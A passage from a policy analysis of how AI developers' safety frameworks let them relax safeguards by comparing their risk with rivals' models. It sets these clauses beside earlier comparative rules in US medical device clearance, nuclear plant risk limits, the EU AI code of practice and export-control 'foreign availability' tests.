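| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Whether another developer has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
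| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own, subject to several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security | Adjust the level of security for its weights |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophic scenario would occur without this particular model | Treat the model as below its critical threshold if so |
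| Microsoft, February 2025 | How much ability the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | Take this into account when rating the model's danger |
| Amazon, February 2025 | How much help the model gives beyond public research and existing tools, which may include AI models | Treat the model as below its threshold if the difference is small |

The clauses about competitors in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies apply to models the company already regards as dangerous. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models while deciding whether it is dangerous. This is harder for outsiders to notice, because if a model never crosses the threshold, the company has no special safeguards to relax and nothing to announce.

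OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. If two developers had the same clause, the duty to stay more protective would prevent them from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. But both could still lower their safeguards almost to the level of a third developer without such a rule.

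An open-weight model could easily do this. Once someone publishes a High model whose safeguards users can remove, almost any filter on a closed model is more protective, so the condition is easy to meet.

When OpenAI's internal safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI lists this as ordinary evidence and does not apply the marginal-risk clause's conditions to it.

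Google DeepMind's clause concerns security, which here means protecting a model's weights from theft. The comparison is most persuasive here because a thief gains little from stealing a model if anyone can download an equally capable one. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow this reasoning for security when the comparison is with open models. It is less clear whether a company may use it to relax other safeguards.

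The clauses spread within about a year and a half. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version dropped the emergency requirement and applied if any rival reached a dangerous level of ability with safeguards weak enough to pose a serious risk to the world. Google DeepMind added its own clause in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April.

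### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Anthropic removed its clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The old version set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match it. Williams and Freund (2026), also of GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new one sets a lower standard, which Anthropic will raise if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. But it no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable, and it now presents stronger measures, such as security against theft by states, as recommendations for the whole industry.

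In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think the company had bound itself.

The current rules for arguing from marginal risk are stricter than the old clause. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add little to what others cause. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must describe what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its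 assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on the old clause would have had an incentive to understate its added risk. That incentive remains because Anthropic still writes the comparison. Readers can now consider that comparison alongside Anthropic's account of the absolute risk, but Anthropic also decides what to redact and must get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

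OpenAI's clause dates from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI still used the framework on 1 September to classify Astra as Critical. The 2025 clause covers both High and Critical models, so OpenAI could cite a rival's carelessness to justify weaker safeguards even at the highest risk level. Whether to keep that option is one of the more consequential decisions in the rewrite.

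### Which baseline the policies use

The competitor clauses rely on a post-AI baseline, but safety frameworks often leave the developer's baseline unclear. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed the frameworks and found that developers were inconsistent in specifying it. Alaga and Chen count a world with only the technology of 2023 as pre-AI. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines can make each new model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

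A single policy can use both a fixed baseline and a comparison with competitors. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. According to a footnote, "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic considers competitors' models later, when it decides whether to go ahead. One advantage of this order is that the release of an equally capable rival model cannot put Anthropic's model back below the threshold.

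Amazon's policy is much less clear about whether the baseline includes competitors' models. The company measures uplift against "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". If "existing tools" includes language models, the threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a better one. Otherwise, the threshold stays roughly where it was, which makes the policy far stricter.

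### How small additions become a large one

The danger that Alaga and Chen describe follows from simple arithmetic. Call the yearly risk before any release R₀, the risk after the first release R₁, and so on up to Rₙ. The risk added by each release is the new level minus the previous one, so the additions sum to:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

When the steps are added up, each level in between is added once and subtracted once, so the sum equals the total rise since the first baseline. Making each step smaller does not limit that rise if developers can take more steps.

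Suppose the yearly risk of some harm starts at 1%, each release adds 0.1 percentage points, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.2 points.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the first baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Second | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Third | 1.3% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
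| Tenth | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

If developers measure each release against the previous one, all ten pass easily and the risk doubles, but the third fails if they measure from the original 1%. Stating the limit as a proportion allows even more risk, because the permitted additions grow with the risk. Ten releases that each raise the current risk by a tenth multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰).

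Risk grows faster with more developers. If five companies each release four models a year, and each model adds 0.1 points, the yearly risk rises by two points in twelve months, although no company has added more than 0.4. A developer whose model would break the rule by adding 0.5 points could instead release three successive versions that add about 0.17 points each and comply. A limit per year instead of per release would stop one developer from doing this, but developers would still have to agree on how to divide a limit for the whole industry, unless a regulator capped the total, as some older safety rules do.

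The Frontier Model Forum's concern that a fixed baseline may hold back careful developers also applies here. If other companies' releases have already raised the risk to 1.3%, a new model that adds no risk would still fail, even though withholding it would protect nobody. The fixed baseline is therefore better for detecting that the total risk is too high than for working out what one company can do about it.

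Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Developers of closed models could plan to tighten filters or restrict access. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, developers would have to rely on measures outside the model, such as DNA screening.

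### When each developer points to the other

The added risks that developers report sum to the total increase only if each developer includes earlier releases in its baseline and excludes later ones. Suppose two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models, and releasing either model or both would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 2%. If each expects the other to publish, each starts from a baseline of 2% and finds that its own release adds nothing. Their reported additions would sum to zero, even though their releases would double the risk.

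The philosopher Derek Parfit analysed cases of this form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither act by itself made a difference, because the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible for that set are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the shooting that group is X and Y, and in the example above it is A and B.

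Parfit accepted counterfactual reasoning in some cases. In another case, X poisons a man, who will die painfully within minutes. Y saves a different person's life by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once, and does it only because the man is about to die anyway. If X had not poisoned him, Y would have left him alone and he would have lived. X alone is therefore the smallest group that could have prevented the man's death by acting differently, and Y does not act wrongly.

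This difference matters for the wording of the clauses. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has already acted. If it would otherwise have kept them, its position resembles Y's in the poisoning case. Anthropic's old clause also covered a rival that was "on track" to pass a threshold. Two developers who acted on such forecasts about each other would be more like the two gunmen, because each would be citing something the other had not yet done. Y also saved a life, so for the comparison to hold fully, a company that lowers its safeguards would have to show some comparable benefit beyond its own savings.

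Meta's definition has the same problem. A model meets Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, the definition excludes any two models that could each enable the same attack, because the attack could happen with only one of them. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

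Courts have faced this problem too. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that better precautions at that mine alone would not have saved the worker. Some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar liability where several models contribute to a harm such as altered intimate images. A company that introduced a safeguard and later weakened it would be especially vulnerable to such claims, since it could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

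### When a rival's model leaves the risk unchanged

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to establish that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that matching them would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. Judging a competitor's model is harder than judging one's own. Competitors also keep some safeguards secret, and outside testers may not discover all of them. Commercial pressure makes errors more likely, because the company saves money if it concludes that the rival has weaker safeguards.

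Both facts about the rival are much easier to establish when its model has open weights. Anyone can download and test the model, and the tester can assume that a determined user will remove its refusals. A company can therefore cite open-weight competitors more credibly than closed ones.

The effect on total risk is harder to determine. Three conditions would have to hold for total misuse risk not to rise: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues, who list these conditions, consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

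Suppose 100 people want help with an attack and all of them use a popular closed model, which refuses. An open-weight model of equal ability exists, but only 30 of them know about it and have the hardware and skill to run it. If the closed developer drops its safeguards because the information is "already available", it helps 70 people who would not have switched to the open-weight model. Combining models can add risk even if everyone can switch. One model might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code, so an attacker with unrestricted access to both could do more than with either alone.

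Accidents are different, because the existence of one model does not protect people from harm caused by another. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice or encourages suicide, the harm grows with the number of people who use chatbots like it. The risk of loss of control also grows with the number of models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers every category of severe risk the company tracks, including AI self-improvement.

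Williams and colleagues leave for later briefs the question of how companies could use these clauses responsibly. Their analysis suggests that a clause is defensible only for a specific kind of misuse, and only if the company has tested the rival's model, has evidence that likely attackers already can and do use it, and has checked what the two models make possible together. None of the frameworks they examined explains how the company would carry out these checks.

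### Restraint, responsibility and cooperation

A company that meets every condition still has to answer a moral objection. People do not usually accept "others are doing it too" as an excuse for endangering lives. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They do note that similar reasoning occasionally appears in virus research, where people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, which limits the argument.

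Marginal risk can also make a developer look better as the rest of the industry gets worse. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 9.6%, and it would be 7.8% without one of them, so each adds about 1.8 points, nearly all of its own 2%. If each instead has a 30% chance, the total is 83.2%, or 76.0% with one developer fewer. Each then adds only 7.2 points, less than a quarter of its own 30%. If all five depend on the same flawed technique, their chances are not independent, and each adds even less.

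These figures correctly measure what would change if one company stopped, which is the question Anthropic's defence depends on. Its 2026 policy describes a collective action problem, in which every party responds sensibly to the others and all end up worse off. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

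An invented example shows what is right about the defence and what it leaves out. Two developers are each deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Each release would bring society benefits worth 10, but a harm of 100 follows if either developer releases. Society loses 80 if both release, 90 if only one does, because the harm is the same but the benefits are halved, and nothing if neither does. A developer that is certain the other will release therefore does better for society by releasing too, even though society would be better off if both held back.

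A standard that takes rivals' behaviour as given gives two companies reason to both hold back only if each already expects the other to do so. It works against cooperation because it ignores the possibility that negotiation, regulation or a public example might change what rivals do. Expecting rivals to lower their safeguards can also make it happen, since each company that lowers its own gives the next one better evidence that nobody else will keep theirs.

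Companies can avoid this problem by making promises that depend on what other companies do, and Anthropic now has three. If it has a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying development if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though this won't necessarily involve a delay.

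In the two-developer example, a pair of such promises could keep both models off the market, but only if each developer could verify what the other was doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so it matters what the policy requires when evidence is missing. The old clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if it had evidence that a rival's were weak, which favoured caution when it was unsure. Two of the new promises require it to do more only if it has strong evidence that rivals' safeguards are good, so without that evidence it can carry on as before.

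On balance, Williams and Freund prefer the new policy to promises that a company would not keep. They were never confident that Anthropic would have paused, and they value the risk reports. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and they argue that if Anthropic blames a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation than it has. They also think the policy gives up a useful signal to governments, which might have acted if a leading developer had paused. They do not expect governments to react the same way to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptably high but still justifies deployment.

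## Earlier rules that compare a product with one already accepted

AI companies that compare their models with rivals' models choose the comparison themselves. US regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants have dealt with similar comparisons for decades, under rules that specify which comparisons a company may make. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models now contains such a rule.

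### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

A company that wants to sell a new medical device of moderate risk in the United States usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. This process is known as 510(k). Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The stricter alternative, premarket approval, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

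Congress set up this system in 1976, when many devices were already in use. Those devices could serve as predicates even though most had never gone through a federal safety review. Each newly cleared device could then serve as a predicate for later ones.

The weakness is that each product in a chain can be similar to the one before it, yet the last can be very different from the first. Suppose each new version of a hip implant has a ball two millimetres wider than the last. No single change looks important, but after ten changes the ball is 20 millimetres wider, and surgeons may have long experience only with the first version.

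In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predicates of the ASR, a DePuy implant in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. They worked back through the predicates of those predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices. A company could also claim equivalence to part of an earlier device, so a new implant could combine features that nobody had tested together. Ardaugh and colleagues note that many predicates have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some have gone out of use because they worked poorly in patients.

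DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010 because too many patients needed revision, a second operation to repair or replace the implant. According to a passage quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the Australian joint registry showed a high revision rate after only nine months compared with all other conventional total hip replacements. Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before the implant went on sale.

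The registry also compared the new product with existing ones, and its comparison worked. It compared patient outcomes, whereas the clearance process had compared the new design with older ones. Developers who compare AI models by their test scores are doing something closer to the clearance process, since a score describes the model rather than what people do with it.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the process at the FDA's request. It concluded that a test of equivalence could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, even if modified. It recommended replacing the process with a new system covering devices before and after sale, though it did not claim that the devices already cleared were unsafe. The FDA replied that it should not eliminate the process but was open to improving it.

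The FDA did tighten the rules for this type of implant. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that in May 2011 the agency ordered manufacturers to study the metal-on-metal hips they had already sold. In 2016 the FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, so they could no longer reach the market by the equivalence route. In an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2013), Redberg had already called for both premarket approval and randomised trials, saying that the first does not always involve the second.

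In 2018 the FDA said it wanted companies to compare their devices with newer predicates, preferably no more than ten years old. This helps if newer devices are safer, but it does not shorten the chain of comparisons behind them, and a manufacturer that always compares its product with the latest one may not notice how far the designs have moved. In 2019 the agency opened an optional route for companies to show that some well-understood types of device meet performance criteria set by the FDA. This addresses drift more directly, because the criteria do not change each time a company sells a slightly different product.

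### Nuclear plants and the yearly chance of core damage

If the owner of a nuclear plant needs permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change how the plant runs or tests equipment, the owner can justify the change by calculating how much risk it adds. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how.

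The owner estimates the yearly frequency of core damage, an accident that severely damages the reactor's fuel, and of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before measures to protect people nearby can take effect. To calculate these frequencies, analysts list the events that could start an accident and work out how often the equipment meant to contain each one would fail. The NRC's limits for core damage are as follows.

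| Rise in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of total risk |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release are ten times lower, and a change must satisfy both sets. If a plant's total appears to be well above 100 in a million, the NRC wants the owner to look for ways to reduce it, even if the proposed increase is very small.

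In an invented example, an owner wants to test a group of emergency valves every two years instead of every year. An accident that requires the valves happens once in 500 years on average, and core damage follows if they fail. With yearly tests, the valves have a 0.1% chance of failing when needed. Testing half as often roughly doubles this to 0.2%, because a hidden fault goes unnoticed for twice as long. The yearly chance of core damage from this cause therefore rises from 2 in a million (0.002 × 0.001) to 4 in a million (0.002 × 0.002). If one in 25 of these core damage accidents leads to a large early release, the yearly chance of such a release rises by 0.08 in a million.

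The rise of 2 in a million falls in the middle row of the table. A plant with a total of 40 in a million could apply, because its new total would be 42, but a plant with a total of 120 normally could not, even though the change is the same. The rise in large early releases is below 0.1 in a million, so it would not require a calculation of the total.

Besides meeting the limits, the owner must show that the plant keeps sufficient safety margins and several independent layers of protection, propose a way to monitor the valves, and describe benefits in proportion to the added risk. The NRC places the burden of justifying the analysis on the owner. It acknowledges that it could in theory have allowed larger increases, but it chose a stricter policy because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

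The limits also restrain cumulative risk, because they stay the same when a plant becomes more dangerous. After about 30 changes like the one to the valves, the plant that started at 40 in a million would reach 100, and further changes of that size would no longer qualify. But under the top row of the table, the same plant could pass 100 in a million through 70 separate changes that each add 0.9, and none of them would automatically require a calculation of the total.

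The NRC tries to close this gap by having owners track earlier changes. The risk model behind each request should ideally include the effects of those changes, and the owner has to list any changes the model does not yet cover, with the calculated effect of each. The NRC wants to see that owners also use these calculations to reduce risk and do not just "systematically increase risk". An owner who combines several changes in one request may not offset added risk from fairly likely events with reduced risk from rare ones such as earthquakes. But the guide is not legally binding, and the NRC treats its numerical limits as approximate.

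In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let reactor owners make more small changes without asking it first. Under its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an owner could use risk calculations to show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. A letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), gives the limits. Each change would have to add less than 0.5 in a million to the frequency of core damage and less than 0.05 in a million to the frequency of a large early release. The plant's total frequencies would have to stay below 100 in a million for core damage and 10 in a million for a large early release.

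This proposal would apply a limit on total risk even to the smallest self-approved changes. A plant's risk could still rise substantially without reaching that limit. If the plant at 40 in a million made 80 changes that each added just under 0.5 in a million, its risk would almost double and remain within the rules. The owner would also judge whether enough layers of protection remained, which NRC staff now check when they review a request under Regulatory Guide 1.174. The committee supports the proposal overall but found little guidance on how owners should make this judgement. It recommended that NRC staff focus on these judgements when they first audit self-approved changes.

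NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) called a different rule the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

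### Reference models in the EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. Before putting such a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not.

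A developer has fewer duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It does not have to arrange independent external testing, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It still has to carry out its own assessment.

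An appendix to the chapter requires the reference model to have gone through the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable, and the EU's AI Office to have received the report on it. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without this assessment. In either case, the developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

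The developer then has to show three things. First, it does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, no known difference in abilities, safeguards or manner of use would foreseeably make the new model more dangerous.

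These conditions suit a developer that releases a smaller, weaker version of a model it has already assessed. They would make it hard to use a closed model as the reference for an open-weight release of the same model, because the two versions would score the same but users could remove the safeguards only from the open-weight one. An older open-weight model would be a more plausible reference, and its public weights would help other developers learn enough about it. Those developers would also need to compare modified versions of both models.

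The Code has some of the same weaknesses as device clearance. Models already on sale in July 2025, like the devices of 1976, can become a baseline without having gone through the new process. A model that qualifies for the lighter duties can probably become a baseline too, since its developer still completes an assessment. Several small increases in ability could then add up across a chain of models without any outsider testing the later ones.

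But each developer must also judge whether the new model's own risks are acceptable, so being similar to the last one is not enough. The European Commission also lists serious incidents involving similar models among the reasons for a developer to reassess its safety framework, so a problem with one model can prompt a review of others. A similar rule might have helped with hip implants whose predicates had failed. However, developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they decide how strictly a new model's risks are judged.

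### Who vouches for the baseline, and who limits the total

| Rule | Who vouches for the baseline | Can the baseline drift? | Is total risk capped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device clearance | The FDA, often only by finding the predicate equivalent to a still earlier device | Yes, every cleared device can become a predicate | No |
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | The plant's owner calculates it and the NRC can check | Yes, but the limits stay fixed | For each reactor, though loosely for very small changes |
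| EU Code | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Yes, through minor increases | Only for each model, by the developer's own criteria |

A rule that allowed the release of an open-weight model unless it was much more dangerous than the last one would resemble device clearance. It would be weaker in one way, because the FDA decides whether two devices are equivalent, while developers of open-weight models usually choose the comparison and judge the result themselves. OpenAI's High threshold is more like the NRC's limit on total risk, because it does not change when a competitor releases a better model.

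The NRC's approach is the strongest of the three against cumulative risk, but it depends on each reactor having one owner, who controls every change to it and can be held accountable for its total risk. The total misuse risk from open-weight models comes from many developers in several countries, so a government would have to set an acceptable total and decide how much of it each release could use up.

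Nuclear engineers can also build their estimates from records of how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics, and a single laboratory trial has shifted expert forecasts of that risk. A limit of one in a million would mean little if reasonable estimates for the same model differed a thousandfold. Governments could instead limit what a model enables people to do, as NTIA's grid does, because testers can measure at least part of that.

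### When nobody can undo the change

Both older systems can tolerate some mistakes because regulators and companies can act on them later. If the valves in the earlier example begin to fail more often, the owner can return to yearly tests. Recalling a hip implant stops surgeons from implanting more of them, although patients who already have one may need another operation. A developer that withdraws an open-weight model cannot stop people from copying the files they already have, so the number of users may keep growing.

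Correcting a problem also depends on someone noticing it. A joint registry records which patient received which implant and whether it needed replacing, and a plant's owner monitors the equipment affected by a change. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no such information.

An equivalence rule is therefore riskier for open weights than for implants, because more of the checking has to happen before release. The NRC expects plant owners to introduce a change more slowly, or only in part, when its effects are uncertain. Developers can similarly offer a model through an interface for a few months before publishing the weights. This would reveal common kinds of misuse while they could still close accounts or strengthen filters. It would reveal less about people who wait for the weights to avoid being monitored, so developers would still have to test modified versions to cover that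 case.

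## Availability elsewhere as a legal test, from export control to SB 53

Since the Export Administration Act of 1979, US exporters have had a legal argument much like the one from marginal risk. If a foreign company already sells a comparable product to the same customers, banning export of the American product costs American companies sales without keeping the technology from anyone. Export law calls the existence of comparable products from other countries "foreign availability". California and New York have since included a related idea in their AI laws, but with a different baseline.

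### The foreign availability test

Congress replaced most of the 1979 act in 2018, but the procedure for claiming foreign availability was still in the regulations in June 2026. It is so out of date that its list of hostile or "controlled" countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been NATO members since 2004. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, lists four criteria in its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, and an item must meet all of them. The last column of the table applies these criteria to AI.

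| Criterion | What it means | Evidence for a machine tool | Evidence for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The destination country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts or local advertisements | A public download page |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The name and address of a foreign factory | A foreign developer |
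| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective | Production figures, set against the country's military needs | One file that anyone can copy |
| Comparable quality | It is alike in function, technical approach, performance and any other feature that led to the control | Manuals or an independent comparison | Tests of the ability that worries the government |

An exporter can start the process with "reasonable evidence", meaning relevant and credible information. If this suggests that foreign availability may exist, the bureau opens an assessment and gathers its own evidence, including from intelligence agencies, so the exporter does not have to prove the case alone. The Secretary of Commerce decides within four months. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the government must lift the national security control or approve the licence, unless it has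 a separate foreign policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding.

A national security override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to 12 more months. During that time the government must try to end the item's availability by negotiating with the countries that supply it. If the talks fail, the government must lift the control. A government that wants to keep a control under this procedure therefore has to try to change what other suppliers do, whereas company clauses about competitors take rivals' behaviour as given. With model weights, however, a successful negotiation could stop only future releases.

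The criterion on quantity also deals with cumulative risk. Suppose a country's armed forces need 50 precision milling machines, and foreign factories can supply 20 of the same quality. That is not a sufficient quantity, because American exports could supply the other 30. An exporter might ask to sell only three, which would make little difference, but ten such licences would supply all 30. The regulation therefore states that exporters should not be able to undo a control through a series of small sales, and it forbids the Secretary to approve a licence on these grounds if the approval would make the control ineffective. This protection does not work for published weights, because a single release can supply everyone.

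An American exporter cannot use another American company's product to show foreign availability. This stops two domestic companies from each justifying its exports by pointing to the other. Most discussions of marginal risk have no equivalent rule, and an attacker doesn't care which country a model comes from.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software was the hardest test of the argument. In the early 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market programs only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key, then a common standard, was 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as hard to guess. Software companies complained that foreign buyers could get stronger encryption elsewhere, and from 1993 the industry supported this with surveys of foreign products. By June 1999, a survey at George Washington University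 had found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption.

The government responded by exempting encryption from the test. It had long classified most encryption as a munition, so the foreign availability procedure did not apply. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, where the procedure would have applied. His executive order declared that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, and that the facts about their availability could not be argued in public or in court without exposing classified information. The Bureau of Industry and Security still exempts the transferred items from mandatory review of foreign availability. The exemption had no time limit, whereas an ordinary override would have expired within 18 months.

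The government's position had a serious argument behind it, because the surveys counted products rather than users. Most people used American operating systems and browsers and would never have installed a separate Swiss or German encryption program. Strong encryption built into the American software would have protected everyone's messages by default, including those of people whom intelligence agencies wanted to monitor. A product can therefore be available without being widely used. Similarly, an attacker who could in principle switch to a rival AI model may not know about it or be able to run it.

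The controls lasted until January 2000, when the government allowed exports of most retail encryption of any strength after a one-time review. Developers could post source code publicly after notifying the government. The government made these changes without a formal finding of foreign availability, and the growth of online commerce was a major reason for them. The controls had probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years, but they also harmed defenders. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys that companies had once built for export.

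### A control that moved with the best open model

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) included its own availability test. The rule would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The bureau used computing power as a rough measure of ability. It would normally have refused licences outside a group of 18 allies and partners, because a single diverted copy could spread around the world. People abroad could still have used the same models through apps and other interfaces.

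For smaller models, the bureau reasoned much as an exporter would in a foreign availability claim. It concluded that controlling their weights would be "ineffective" because the weights were already in many countries and foreign developers offered similar models. But the bureau reached this conclusion itself, without a claimant or an assessment. The formal procedure would not have applied to the larger models, because it covers only national security controls and the bureau's official reason for controlling their weights was regional stability.

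The rule did not cover published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and concluded that for now the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. It cited the 2024 NTIA report and promised to keep watching.

Open models nevertheless determined which closed models the rule covered. A closed model needed no licence if it was trained with less computing power than it would take to match the most capable published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If someone published a model whose scores would normally take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need an export licence. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff described this as a scale that floats upwards and joked that comparing a closed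 model with the published ones might cause nightmares.

The bureau justified the moving limit by arguing that nobody would bother to steal the weights of a closed model when a better one was free to download. This argument is good if the open model is better at the dangerous task, but general benchmarks can't establish that. A closed model trained heavily in biology might score lower overall than the best open model and still be more useful for making a weapon. The bureau itself noted that closed developers had private methods for getting more ability from the same computing power, so a limit based on computing power could exempt a closed model that was better than its open rival.

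The limit also depended on what people chose to publish. Anyone could publish a powerful model without a licence or justification, and the rule would then stop controlling every weaker closed model. Each exemption would be reasonable given what was already public, but the rule had no way to limit further releases.

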